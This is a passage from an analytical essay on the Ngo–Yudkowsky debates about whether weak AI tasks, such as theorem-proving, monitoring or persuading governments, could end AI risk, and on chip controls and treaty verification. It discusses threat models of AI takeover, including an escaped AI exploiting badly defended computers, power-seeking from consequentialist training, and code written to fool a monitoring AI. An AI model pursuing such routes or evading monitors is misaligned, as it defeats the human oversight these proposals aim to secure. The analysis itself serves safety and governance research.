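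He thought the most likely outcome was that governments would not react at all, much as they had not prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before mortgages began to default. He put the chance of this at over 50% for any one government, such as the American or British one. He allowed that cabinet officials from two governments might hold a discussion.

Ngo and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic. Ngo said one could conclude that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. He wasn't predicting this, but he thought Yudkowsky was choosing only the gloomy interpretations. Yudkowsky called the idea absurdly optimistic. He said the American drug regulator had stopped hospitals from using their own virus tests, and there was still no effective global ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens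 more dangerous to study them. Ngo then asked what could have led anyone to predict such severe lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted them and hadn't even realised they were an option.

The pandemic does show that governments can take drastic measures within weeks, but they took them after people had started dying. Yudkowsky worried about a disaster that would leave no survivors to learn from it.

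He did say the world would be "VASTLY safer" if only two centralised actors could ever build AGI, although he would still put the chance of survival below 50%. Two governments in sole control would have more time, but they would still have to solve alignment.

### Competent power

In his write-up of 25 September, Ngo tried to make the disagreement about governments more precise. For any measure against AI risk, he asked how seriously decision-makers would have to take the risk to adopt it, and how powerful and competent they would have to be for it to make much difference. He combined the two into the amount of "competent power" applied, and ranked eight historical efforts roughly by this quantity, based mainly on what the United States had put in. He then matched three AI measures to points on the list. He called the results "wild speculations" because he had only just thought of the scale.

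| Benchmark, from least to most | Ngo's notes | AI measure he placed there | Yudkowsky's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning chemical and biological weapons | | The US and China stop any other country from becoming a leader in AI | Wholly false; closer to the First World War |
| Covid-19 | mRNA vaccines, lockdowns, mask mandates | | |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | | | |
| International Space Station | About $75 billion from the US | | |
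| Climate change | Over $154 billion from the US, not spent very effectively | The US and China enforce a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy | |
| Project Apollo | $156 billion in 2019 dollars; 400,000 people at its peak | The US and China launch a joint AGI project in good faith | Strange to rank this as the hardest |
| First World War | | | |
| Second World War | | | Starts to buy significant time, but nothing close to it will happen |

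Ngo ranked the joint project highest of his three measures. He had thought of the space race as zero-sum, and was surprised to read that Kennedy and Johnson had offered the Soviet Union a joint Moon mission and that Khrushchev had reportedly come close to accepting. The precedent is encouraging, but a partner who cheated on a joint AGI project might end up with the AGI, rather than only the prestige that cheating on a Moon mission would have brought.

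Yudkowsky found the order strange because the United States and China could launch a joint project by themselves, whereas Ngo's other two measures required them to impose conditions on unwilling countries. In his view, political coordination gets harder with the number of countries, how completely they all have to comply, and how reluctant their elites and populations are, and it very quickly becomes impossible or takes the effort of a world war.

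This criticism is fair because the scale mixes the cost of a programme with the difficulty of getting others to agree to it. Apollo was enormously expensive but needed no foreign government's consent, while non-proliferation needed the consent of nearly all of them and cost much less.

Yudkowsky did not comment on the ban on autonomous AIs. Ngo had imagined the ban arising from the ordinary pressures that make other technologies illegal.

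### Why AI is harder to ban than nerve gas

Yudkowsky objected most sharply to the idea that two countries could keep everyone else from leading in AI with only about as much effort as a ban on chemical weapons, which he called "politically crazy talk". People hated chemical weapons, he argued, and both the public and the elites saw a common interest in nobody having them. Nobody was making large profits from infrastructure that private parties could use to produce them. An AI ban would mean closing chip factories and large computing clusters in many countries that were profiting from them, and making sure that nobody built replacements. Many of these countries were American allies, and they would be especially unwilling to sign a treaty that let the United States and China forge ahead.

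He himself compared it to banning advanced metal-forging techniques that were already in use around the world, so that nobody could overtake the two powers in making aircraft. He thought such a ban would require credible threats of military action against former allies.

Carl Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than a chemical weapons ban. Chemical weapons had little military use, which he said was central to the deal, and some countries have still used them since. The ban on biological weapons, which Ngo had grouped with it, "failed completely". The Soviet Union agreed to it and then built the largest bioweapons programme in history, and the United States could not be sure the programme existed.

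Ngo's lowest placement looks clearly wrong, since two critics who disagreed about much else both opposed it. But Shulman also thought the metal-forging comparison was too pessimistic.

### A single supply chain for chips

Metal forging is cheap and exists all over the world, but the most advanced chips, Shulman pointed out, come from a single global supply chain. Governments can therefore control dangerous AI at a few factories if it needs large amounts of computing power, though he added that the situation gets a lot worse if it needs very little. He also suggested that sharing the technology with allies, or at least letting them station monitors in the United States, would reduce conflict with them.

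On 4 October Yudkowsky wrote that this had changed his mind somewhat. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so governments might be able to lock up AI chips with "only WW1 levels of cooperation instead of WW2". (On 25 September he had already said the First World War, so he had either become more pessimistic in between or was now thinking of a stricter lock.)

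He doubted that the lock would last. Other countries might copy the supply chain, even if their chips were a generation or two behind. Launching cruise missiles at every attempt to build a second ASML would again mean threatening former allies with military force, which he counted as an effort on the scale of the Second World War. He asked Shulman whether Earth could build another ASML if aliens landed and seized the existing one.

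Shulman read the question as including ASML's many suppliers, since one of its most advanced machines has over 100,000 parts, some unique. He thought Earth would fail to rebuild that capacity in 2 years but succeed in 10. China had already spent tens of billions of dollars and gained only a share of the market for older chips. With a trillion dollars, China would be substantially more likely to succeed. However, the knowledge is mostly in people's heads and in networks of firms, and a huge subsidy might attract contractors who are better at getting money than at building machines. Yudkowsky said the estimate sounded reasonable as far as he knew.

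Events since then fit it quite well. ASML has never sold a customer in China its most advanced type of machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. A country that is trying hard, with help from the original company's former engineers, seems to need about a decade to get that far.

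A lock lasting 2 to 10 years would be very valuable if Yudkowsky's window of 3 months to 2 years is right. But it would stop only the production of new chips. Existing chips would keep working, so an agreement would have to deal with them separately.

At the end of his write-up, Ngo said he expected governments and wider society to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into Covid-19, and possibly, though not probably, as much as into climate change. On his own scale, effort at the Covid-19 level would be enough only for the measure that Yudkowsky and Shulman thought he had badly underestimated, and not for the ban on autonomous AIs or the joint project. He wrote that the levels of effort required were too high to justify the optimism about AI governance he had at the start of the debate. He now thought AI risk was higher than he had before, although he found Yudkowsky's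 arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected.

### Arms control with and without inspectors

Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to arms control in a later conversation, where Ngo argued that people would find better ways to control AI once they knew more about how it worked. Before modern machine learning, hardly anyone would have thought of limiting computing power, because algorithms seemed to matter much more. Similarly, nobody could have planned nuclear arms control effectively before knowing how uranium enrichment works.

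Yudkowsky replied that once countries knew specific things about biological weapons, they wrote specific treaties about them, and the treaties failed. Shulman said this happened because the great powers did not care much about biological weapons. They signed a treaty that had no provision for verification and allowed "defensive" research, which he considered practically as bad as offensive research. He added that the nuclear and chemical treaties did provide for verification, which worked. The equivalent failure for AI, he said, would be for countries to sign "a nice unenforced statement of AI safety principles" and then secretly go on building dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky found this incredibly plausible.

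This answers part of Yudkowsky's appeal to history, since some past treaties did include inspectors. On Shulman's account, good treaties are rare because countries accept intrusive inspections only when they care about the result.

Ngo imagined a Yudkowsky of the 1930s predicting that, thirty years after the first nuclear weapon, anybody could build one in a back yard and governments would be too incompetent to prevent it. Ngo doubted that he could have refuted this at the time. Yudkowsky accepted that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well and gave several reasons:

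- Not every country can mine uranium.
- Centrifuges remained difficult to build outside the most developed countries.
- The great powers had no interest in letting the technology spread.
- Nobody gains by starting a global nuclear war.

He said AGI lacked the most important of these advantages, which was that nuclear bombs did not produce "streams of gold" and then ignite the atmosphere if someone turned the stream up past an unpredictable point. When Ngo said that nuclear power was in many ways a stream of gold, Yudkowsky compared nuclear power plants to narrow AI. A country can get more wealth by building more plants, and some designs help others get weapons, but the plants have no unmarked dial that produces more and more money until it destroys the world.

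Yudkowsky said he would be much more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if a more powerful AGI brought no more wealth, if everyone could see which button destroyed the world, and if AGI consisted entirely of hardware. He included the last condition because better software might let people build the same AI with far fewer chips.

### From ten thousand chips to forty-five

Ngo asked how much people could gain by improving algorithms while the hardware stayed the same, and cited OpenAI's estimate of a 44-fold improvement in 7 years. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to train a neural network to a fixed level of skill at recognising images fell by that factor between 2012 and 2019.

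Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes 10,000 chips today and that software keeps improving at this rate. After t years, the same training takes

10,000 ÷ 44^(t/7) chips.

After 7 years this is 10,000 ÷ 44, or about 230 chips, and after 10 years about 45. More recent estimates are worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of threefold per year for language models.

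| Years from now | Chips needed, 44-fold gain per 7 years | Chips needed, threefold gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 3,400 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 670 | 41 |
| 7 | 230 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | Less than 1 |

Smaller clusters are much harder for inspectors to find. A cluster of 10,000 modern AI chips, with its servers and cooling, draws roughly 13 megawatts, as much as a small town, and inspectors can find it from electricity records or satellite images. Forty-five chips draw about 60 kilowatts and would fit in the basement of an office building.

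The inspectors' records also have to become much more accurate. If inspectors can account for 99% of the chips in a country with a million AI chips, the missing 10,000 are enough for one dangerous project, provided somebody gathers them in one place. After 7 years at the slower rate, they are enough for 44 projects, and after 10 years, for more than 200. To ensure that the missing chips could not supply even one project, inspectors would have to account for 99.98% of the total after 7 years and more than 99.995% after 10.

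The calculation is crude, because progress at recognising images may be a poor guide to progress towards AGI, and a group with too few chips can sometimes just train for longer. Chips also improve, which makes the inspectors' task harder. But the calculation gives a definite meaning to Yudkowsky's claim that feasible monitoring would not be enough once the know-how had spread. A regime can work well at first and fail a few years later even if nobody breaks its rules on chips.

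Yudkowsky thought a 44-fold gain was manageable. He accepted that if governments controlled all the training chips and nobody could rent large clusters, the great powers could keep an AGI locked up for those 7 years, provided it was well-behaved, with clearly labelled dangers that nobody was tempted to increase. He worried more about a change as large as the start of deep learning, which he dated to 2006. After such a change, the powers would have to control individual chips. Ngo did not expect another one, because he thought neural networks had been improving fairly continuously for decades. Yudkowsky recalled that neural networks had hardly featured among the solutions when Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of its users' film ratings.

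### The treaty MIRI now wants

In 2021 Yudkowsky assumed that a strict global regime would not happen. In March 2023 he called for one in *Time* magazine, saying governments should shut down all large computing clusters and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI followed in January 2024 with a new strategy that put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and it began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

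Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, published a full draft of such an agreement in November 2025, after feedback from Soares and others. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it uses:

- Nobody may train an AI with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval, and the coalition monitors it.
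- Training with less than 10^22 FLOP is free of controls.

These limits are strict enough that nobody would be allowed to use the same methods to train from scratch an equal of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using AIs that already existed.

Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one place outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic 5 × 10^14 operations per second each, they would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. A secret project of this size would therefore be slow unless its software improved.

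To find existing chips, the coalition would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, mainly to tell whether somebody was running an existing AI or training a new one. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could eventually replace some of the visits. Scher and colleagues reject the cheaper option of registering only new chips. They argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, and that each superpower would assume the other was hiding some.

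The most controversial part is a ban on research that makes general AI more capable or that undermines the verification. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the idea but see no alternative. If research cut the computation needed threefold each year, the clusters that had to be monitored would shrink at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. After four years, 16 chips would do the work of about 1,300 today. A single discovery can also bring more than a year's progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes.

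Countries that refused to join would face export controls. A state caught working on superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The halt might last for decades. One possible condition for ending it is a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. This is close to Ngo's joint project, but it would come at the end of the process and be monitored much more strictly.

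AI has no important role in any of this. Yudkowsky asked why people don't do it now, and MIRI's answer is, in effect, that they should. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, much as Yudkowsky said in 2021. They expect it to appear once world leaders understand the risk, and they propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency and confidence-building. Starting this way is a reasonable preparation for a change of opinion, but it does little to show that one will come. Even an agreement between the United States and China would not be enough without global enforcement. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might give a couple of years.

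### Slowing down without stopping

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, described a race between the United States and China that ends in catastrophe. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a milder proposal from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors. Under his Plan A, the two countries would keep developing AI at an agreed pace. Each would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing.

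The plan relies on the fact that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first round of verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. In case the deal broke down, each side could hold switches that disable the other's new chips. They could also put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without bloodshed or starting a world war.

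Hidden chips matter less under Plan A than under MIRI's plan. A covert project with 1% of the world's computing power could not keep pace with open projects that had the other 99%. Under MIRI's halt, the open projects would not be advancing, and a covert project might eventually do what everyone else had agreed not to do. But the open projects under Plan A would be approaching dangerous AI, so somebody would have to know when to stop, and their new algorithms might leak to the covert project. The choice between the plans depends largely on whether covert or permitted projects seem more dangerous.

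AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* says such an agreement would require chip tracking, mechanisms built into the chips and an international chip registry. It also describes a fallback without China, in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year and uses it for automated alignment research, while sabotaging projects that refuse to cooperate.

### Where monitoring stands in late 2026

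Researchers have worked out verification methods in much more detail than anyone had in 2021. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in the chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblowers. They also warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies. Scher and colleagues likewise consider remote checks immature, and point out that an owner could defeat some of them by not updating a chip's software. Physical inspections could start sooner, but only if governments let inspectors in.

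Governments already use the supply chain that Shulman pointed to, though for a different purpose. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to stay ahead of it, but the controls don't limit domestic AI training. The United States has also been willing to negotiate them. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Such controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually remove the bottleneck that a joint agreement would rely on.

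Smuggling shows how hard it is to keep count of AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China the year before. Its median estimate was 140,000, enough for fourteen clusters of 10,000. The wide range is as worrying as the median, because inspectors would have to start with a reliable list of chips. Smugglers had every reason to avoid records, though, and counting could be easier under an agreement if China helped trace the chips.

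Talks between the two governments were at a very early stage in autumn 2026. The Center for American Progress (2026), another Washington think tank, reported plans for a dialogue on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The dialogue would follow up on a May summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and prepare for Xi's visit to the United States in late September, though another report denied that it would happen. A meeting led by a cabinet secretary would be about as much as Yudkowsky had allowed for in 2021. On 8 September Bessent also ruled out a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Ngo's monitoring was supposed to remove this fear, but that will be hard while neither side lets the other inspect its data centres.

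The two countries have no agreement limiting AI training, so there is nothing yet for an AI to help verify. Companies do use AI to monitor their own agents and audit their models. This protects a company from its own systems, but a foreign government learns nothing from it unless the company shares the results.

AI could be more useful to inspectors than the 2021 discussion suggested. It could compare millions of chip sales with electricity bills and satellite images faster than human analysts can. It might also protect secrets, whose exposure Scher and colleagues list among the main drawbacks of verification. An AI sealed inside a data centre could read a rival's training code, report only whether the work broke the agreed limits, and then be erased, so no foreign inspector would see the code. Both countries would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the AI and that nobody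 could write code to fool it. Aligning this AI is a much smaller problem than aligning one to carry out a pivotal act, and engineers from both countries could test it together on deliberate violations before relying on it.

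## Whether the candidates fail for one shared reason

Yudkowsky rejected monitoring about as quickly as he had rejected the other five candidate tasks, and he may have given the same answer each time. A shared reason for failure would make it less likely that at least one task works. Suppose each of the six has a 10% chance of ending the acute risk period. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If a single obstacle would defeat all six together, the chance is still 10%.

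### The rock and the one-line program

On 8 September Ngo suggested an AI that outputs only a short, general description of a plan. Yudkowsky answered that he could write a very safe one himself, with a single line of code that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" Like the rock he had offered three days earlier, this program is harmless and useless.

He said he would respond to a more serious plan by asking why it had been too hard for anyone to think of already. If finding the plan required understanding many complicated things about the world and steering through them accurately, the AI that found it would be very dangerous unless it was steering exactly where people hoped. If finding it required nothing like that, the plan could not save the world.

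Ngo said he had no particular plan and was trying to get clear about consequentialism. He agreed that we can say little about how extremely advanced AIs work and have to reason from what they are asked to do. But he was talking about systems only just intelligent enough to make plans and do research that people can't. Three days earlier he had acknowledged to Yudkowsky that he should think more about which pivotal acts he would be willing to defend. Yudkowsky was therefore mostly answering sketches, which made a general dilemma convenient, since he could use it to reject a proposal before anyone had worked out the details.

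The dilemma covers every task, since any task either can end the risk period or can't. The dispute is over Yudkowsky's claim that every task that can end it needs an AI that would kill people by default, which Ngo could refute with a single exception.

### The claim becomes firmer in 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone, and several items restate the dilemma. The example is now a sponge instead of the rock. He wrote that a sponge is very safe, but that building one does not prevent Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

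Yudkowsky called what his opponents were looking for a "pivotal weak act" and set three conditions for it. The AI must be weak enough to be safe without special precautions. Its action must be powerful enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. And people must be unable to do the same thing now without AI. He wrote that nothing meets all three conditions and that there is no reason anything should.

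Yudkowsky's explanation is that it takes a lot of power to change the world so much that nobody can build an AGI. The people who have to be stopped would resist, and they are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them. A group that can't overcome them on its own therefore needs an AI that can come up with ideas the group was not close to having. He also argued that an AI learns most safely where it can fail a million times without serious consequences. But nobody can practise burning all the world's GPUs a thousand times, because other people would notice.

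In 2021 he had put this more cautiously, telling Ngo that no act within human reach existed "so far as I can tell". In the 2022 list he still says that none of the difficulties is impossible in principle, but he goes from not having seen a weak pivotal act to denying that any exist. The main new support is that people had looked for one and found none. This is modest evidence, because the field was small and the third condition excludes some of what they might have found. For example, MIRI's draft treaty would suspend the risk period if governments enforced it, but it does not count as a weak pivotal act because people could start on it today.

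In the list, Yudkowsky does object to relying on restraint. He wrote that if the leading groups all hold back, they only postpone the disaster unless progress in both chips and software stops everywhere. MIRI's later treaty was meant to bring about that worldwide stop, so the objection amounts to a doubt about whether governments would agree.

In another passage, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes the dilemma easier to escape than it sounds. An engineering AI with a 40% chance of killing that many would not be too dangerous by this standard, though running it would be appallingly reckless.

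### Six rejections side by side

The table sets out Yudkowsky's objection to each candidate in autumn 2021 and the most favourable thing he said about it.

| Candidate task | Too weak or too dangerous? | What Yudkowsky conceded | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Too weak | A superhuman prover without agency might be much easier to build than other superhuman AIs | Technical: no known theorem would end the risk period |
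| Science and engineering | Analysing data is too weak; designing nanosystems is too dangerous | A narrow nanoengineer is among the more plausible miracles | Technical |
| Answering questions and writing plans | Weak plans are useless; powerful ones are dangerous | A planner for imagined situations would be noticeably less dangerous | Technical |
| Alignment research | Too dangerous; literature reviews are too weak | Building a friendly AI is the one useful thing he could think of for a mind barely smarter than a human | Technical |
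| Persuading governments | Too dangerous | Nothing in his one-sentence reply | Technical, though the aim is political |
| Monitoring AI projects | Too weak at any level governments would accept | Locking up AI chips might take only as much cooperation as the First World War | Political |

Theorem-proving and monitoring are both too weak, but for unrelated reasons. A perfectly safe theorem prover would still leave every other AI project running, whoever was in government. Monitoring could work if inspectors had enough power, but Yudkowsky objected that governments would not give it to them, and improving AI safety would not change that.

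The two tasks he considered too dangerous also differ. An AI that can talk a president into anything is dangerous because of the skill people want from it. Alignment research is dangerous partly because of its subject, but he also objected that people would have to trust the AI doing it before they knew how to make it trustworthy. He didn't raise this circular problem in his reply about persuasion.

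According to the argument about red and blue cars, an AI good enough at one task will probably be good at taking over the world too. The argument matters most for the proposals to have AI do science or write plans, and to some extent for alignment research. Refuting it would make a narrow AI scientist look much safer, but would not answer Yudkowsky's objections to theorem-proving, monitoring and persuasion. So the dilemma is better understood as a summary of several arguments than as a separate argument. That gives more reason for hope than a single obstacle would, because a mistake in one argument need not be repeated in the others.

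The rejections do share a pattern. When a proponent repairs a proposal that was too dangerous, the objection becomes that it isn't useful enough. Ngo's persuasive AI is too dangerous. If it only searches for evidence that people then check, it becomes safe enough, but Yudkowsky can ask why they don't start now. An AI scientist that only reads data is safer than one that runs experiments, but Yudkowsky knew of no pivotal act for it. Each reply may be correct, but together they don't rule out a version in between that is both safe and useful.

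### Doom by default

In his first session with Yudkowsky, Ngo made the more basic complaint that the difficulty seemed to come from the pivotal-act framing itself, which "builds in doom by default". He was replying to Yudkowsky's remark that people can always stay hopeful by knowing too little to rule hope out, and that a wiser person would ask what they positively know that makes alignment look feasible. Ngo thought the remark was fair. Yudkowsky offered to discuss the framing if Ngo considered it a crux, and said it was a big crux for him because many people are optimistic on the assumption that less dangerous uses of AGI can save the world. Ngo preferred to stay with one line of discussion.

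The complaint is partly about the burden of proof. If the world is doomed unless somebody acts, a candidate task is worthless until its proponent shows that it would be enough to prevent that. But a task that only lowers the risk is worth having if nobody knows whether the world is doomed.

How much a weak safety measure helps depends on how great the danger was to begin with. If ten groups each build an AGI, and each has a 2% chance of destroying the world with it, the world survives with a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. A measure that halves each group's chance of destroying the world raises this to 90%. If each group instead has a 90% chance of destroying the world, survival is practically impossible, and the same measure raises its probability only to 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. Ngo and Yudkowsky could therefore agree completely about what a task would do and still disagree about whether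 it was worth mentioning.

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Paul Christiano argued that no particular act needs to be pivotal to greatly reduce the risk, and that looking for one leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies should do. He thought aligned AIs could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating the dangers of unaligned AI, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. An AI that escapes today might make money in neglected markets and break into badly defended computers. It would have fewer chances to do either if aligned AIs were already doing the profitable work and had patched the computers.

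Two of Christiano's three routes are candidates that Ngo had proposed, but in Christiano's versions neither has to be sufficient alone, which answers the charge that they are too weak. This doesn't fully answer the other charge, because filling the economy with AIs uses up free energy safely only if those AIs are aligned. Christiano thought the early ones could be, but someone who doubts this will see his third route as a way of putting dangerous AIs in more places.

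### Whether small gains can keep up

A reader who commented on the first transcript described how weak uses might reinforce each other. Somewhat aligned AIs would make people slightly less likely to build unaligned ones. The average AI would then be better aligned, which would improve the next generation in turn, and the effect would compound. The reader did not expect this to happen but noted that Yudkowsky's model ruled it out. The reader also questioned whether a group either has AGI or doesn't, as Yudkowsky seems to assume in his account of the risk period.

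Yudkowsky says in his list that two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five others will be able to. The number of groups grows from one to six in two years, or by a factor of about 2.4 a year. As long as each group's chance of causing a disaster is fairly small, the total risk is roughly that chance times the number of groups. To keep the total from rising, improvements in alignment would have to cut each group's risk by about 60% a year, much more than the slight improvements the reader had in mind.

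But the rate at which groups multiply can change. If chip controls held the number of groups to two after two years, each group's risk would have to fall by only about 30% a year. So monitoring that is far too weak to end the danger could still halve what people need from alignment research. Yudkowsky judged each task separately, against the whole problem and with the same window of 3 months to 2 years. Judging them this way misses this kind of benefit, and two or three of his candidates would lengthen the window.

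The short window is still a reasonable guess. MIRI's treaty proposal estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused. With so little time, improvements would have to compound very fast. The window matters much less for theorem-proving, which wouldn't stop the other projects no matter how much time people had.

### Gradual processes

Andrew Critch, who had warned Yudkowsky that gloom about coordination can be self-fulfilling, made the political case against pivotal acts in 2022. He thought it safer to pursue the same result through a process spread across many institutions and states, because no single step would then have to change the whole world. He also worried that if a company's staff plan to disable everybody else's computers by force, outsiders have good reason to distrust the company and competitors have a reason to race.

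Several candidates would fit into such a process, and none of them would have to be pivotal. AI could help find evidence of misbehaviour, the evidence could persuade officials to support inspections, and inspections could give alignment researchers more time.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that he welcomed discussion of gradual processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as too villainous to talk about. He thought something more sudden would probably be necessary. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer". A careful project that attempts nothing drastic is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may be more likely to follow, because a careless project then goes ahead. Bensinger expected careful projects to be much slower than careless ones even without extra committees and procedures, which would slow them further.

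He also objected that when a plan has many steps and participants, it becomes hard to see which step is difficult and what kind of thinking it requires. This applies directly to the candidates, and it is a fair warning about the chain from evidence to inspections. The weak point in that chain is officials' decision to restrict a profitable industry, and describing the other steps in detail does not strengthen that step.

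Bensinger's example of a gentler pivotal act was to have an AGI build detailed simulations of human brains. Thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers could then monitor AGI projects and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would destroy far less than melting all GPUs, but it would still need a very powerful AI, because reproducing a human brain in software is an enormous scientific task. The proposal is therefore a poor way out of the dilemma.

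Another participant complained that the definition of a pivotal act excludes useful gradual measures, such as a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Even if this process works, 64% of developers are still careless after two years. That is about four of the six groups in Yudkowsky's scenario, and he assumes that any one of them is enough to end the world. But the measure would be very worthwhile if careless developers only raised the risk somewhat.

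The participant gave a planned pivotal act about a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave gradual processes the same range. Neither offered a calculation, and they disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly or in jumps.

### Between weak and dangerous

Shah's summary of the debate, which he circulated on 6 November 2021, shows which candidates Yudkowsky's general argument covers. Shah reconstructed it in four steps:

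1. AI keeps improving until somebody has AGI, and then either the world ends or someone uses the AGI for a pivotal act.
2. In both cases the AI has to produce plans that change the world, which takes consequentialist reasoning.
3. Training selects for this reasoning without settling what it aims at, and most aims lead an AI to seek survival and power.
4. No method that people have suggested avoids this.

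The argument is relevant to science, plan-writing and alignment research, but not to inspectors. Shah noted that Ngo was also more hopeful about coordination, though the debate hardly covered it. In emails with Shah about the draft, Yudkowsky objected to a sentence saying that catastrophe follows "unless we find a way" to constrain an AI's goals. He preferred to say that we should expect a catastrophe by default, because he didn't want to rule out other kinds of solution.

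Shah gave three reasons for being more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He hoped imperfect precautions would hold long enough for a pivotal act, he saw a real chance that AIs would have good enough aims without much special effort, and he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest systems. He wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on whether narrow AI could do alignment research better than people, which seemed to him a major crux.

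The two then discussed a case in which an AI learns to answer tweets and emails from people's ratings of its replies, while it is still too weak to harm or fool them, and somebody later uses a more capable version for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky said the act would be far outside anything in the training. He knew of no pivotal task that people could teach an AI with a large supply of correctly labelled examples, and no remedy except to train it for something too small to be pivotal. Shah saw no particular reason for the later AI to be safe, but no great reason for it to be unsafe either. He would not be hugely shocked if it had learned the right aims from the easy cases.

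Shah told Yudkowsky that he was most confused by how confident Yudkowsky was. He usually agreed that a guarantee of safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but he didn't see why people would almost certainly die without the solution. Yudkowsky compared AI to rockets. The forces in a rocket are large compared with the strength of its materials, so an engineer who gets something wrong rarely finds that the steel was stronger than expected. The comparison is a reason to expect trouble, but by itself it doesn't show how much trouble to expect at the level of ability a particular candidate needs. Rocket engineers also learn a great deal from small tests.

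Shah suspected that this was the real difference. He accepted that people die if they first lose control of a misaligned superintelligence, but mostly rejected the further claim that work on controllable AIs teaches them almost nothing about it. Yudkowsky replied that early failures do teach something. The researchers who hoped to make great progress on machine intelligence in one summer at Dartmouth in the 1950s learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to build AGI a year or two later.

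A middle range clearly exists for some tasks. General agents have proved a famous conjecture and solved research problems in physics without trying to take over, and people in 2021 had good reason to doubt that this would happen so safely. However, Yudkowsky pointed out in a later conversation with Ngo that the tasks AI masters surprisingly early are the ones that turn out to need surprisingly shallow thinking. A program won at Go, which people had expected to require deep thought, but machine learning struggled for years with the rarest road conditions, although people had expected driving to suit it. This is a reason not to extrapolate from what AI has done safely, since a list of those tasks over-represents the easy ones. These examples also show how badly people judge difficulty in advance, which should make everyone less sure that the tasks capable of ending the risk period are the ones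 that need deep thinking.

MIRI closed the series in March 2022 with a public question session, where one participant explained that examples of safe AI and examples of powerful AI don't show that an AI can be both. The participant compared this to claiming to picture a number that is both odd and even, then trying to prove it by showing that 7 is odd and 14 is even. The participant asked Shah to describe one hopeful future in full detail, because almost nobody had visibly tried. Shah answered that his scheme for AIs to debate each other had been such an attempt, but had ended up too inefficient to be plausible. He preferred to think about many possible futures at once, and another participant observed that any single future becomes improbable once someone fills in its details.

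Asking for a hopeful story is reasonable if it is a test of consistency. The story doesn't have to be likely, but its AI has to be equally capable throughout. Few of the candidate tasks had such a story in 2021, though failing to supply one in a live chat is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Soares's two cruxes

At the end of the later conversation, Soares said the disagreement seemed to come down to two big cruxes. The first was whether "deep generality" is a good concept, and in particular whether it would push AI quickly from unthreatening to threatening. This crux included whether the AIs people build would acquire deep generality before systems without it had ended the acute risk period. The second was how easy it would be to end that period, for example by politics or unthreatening AI alone.

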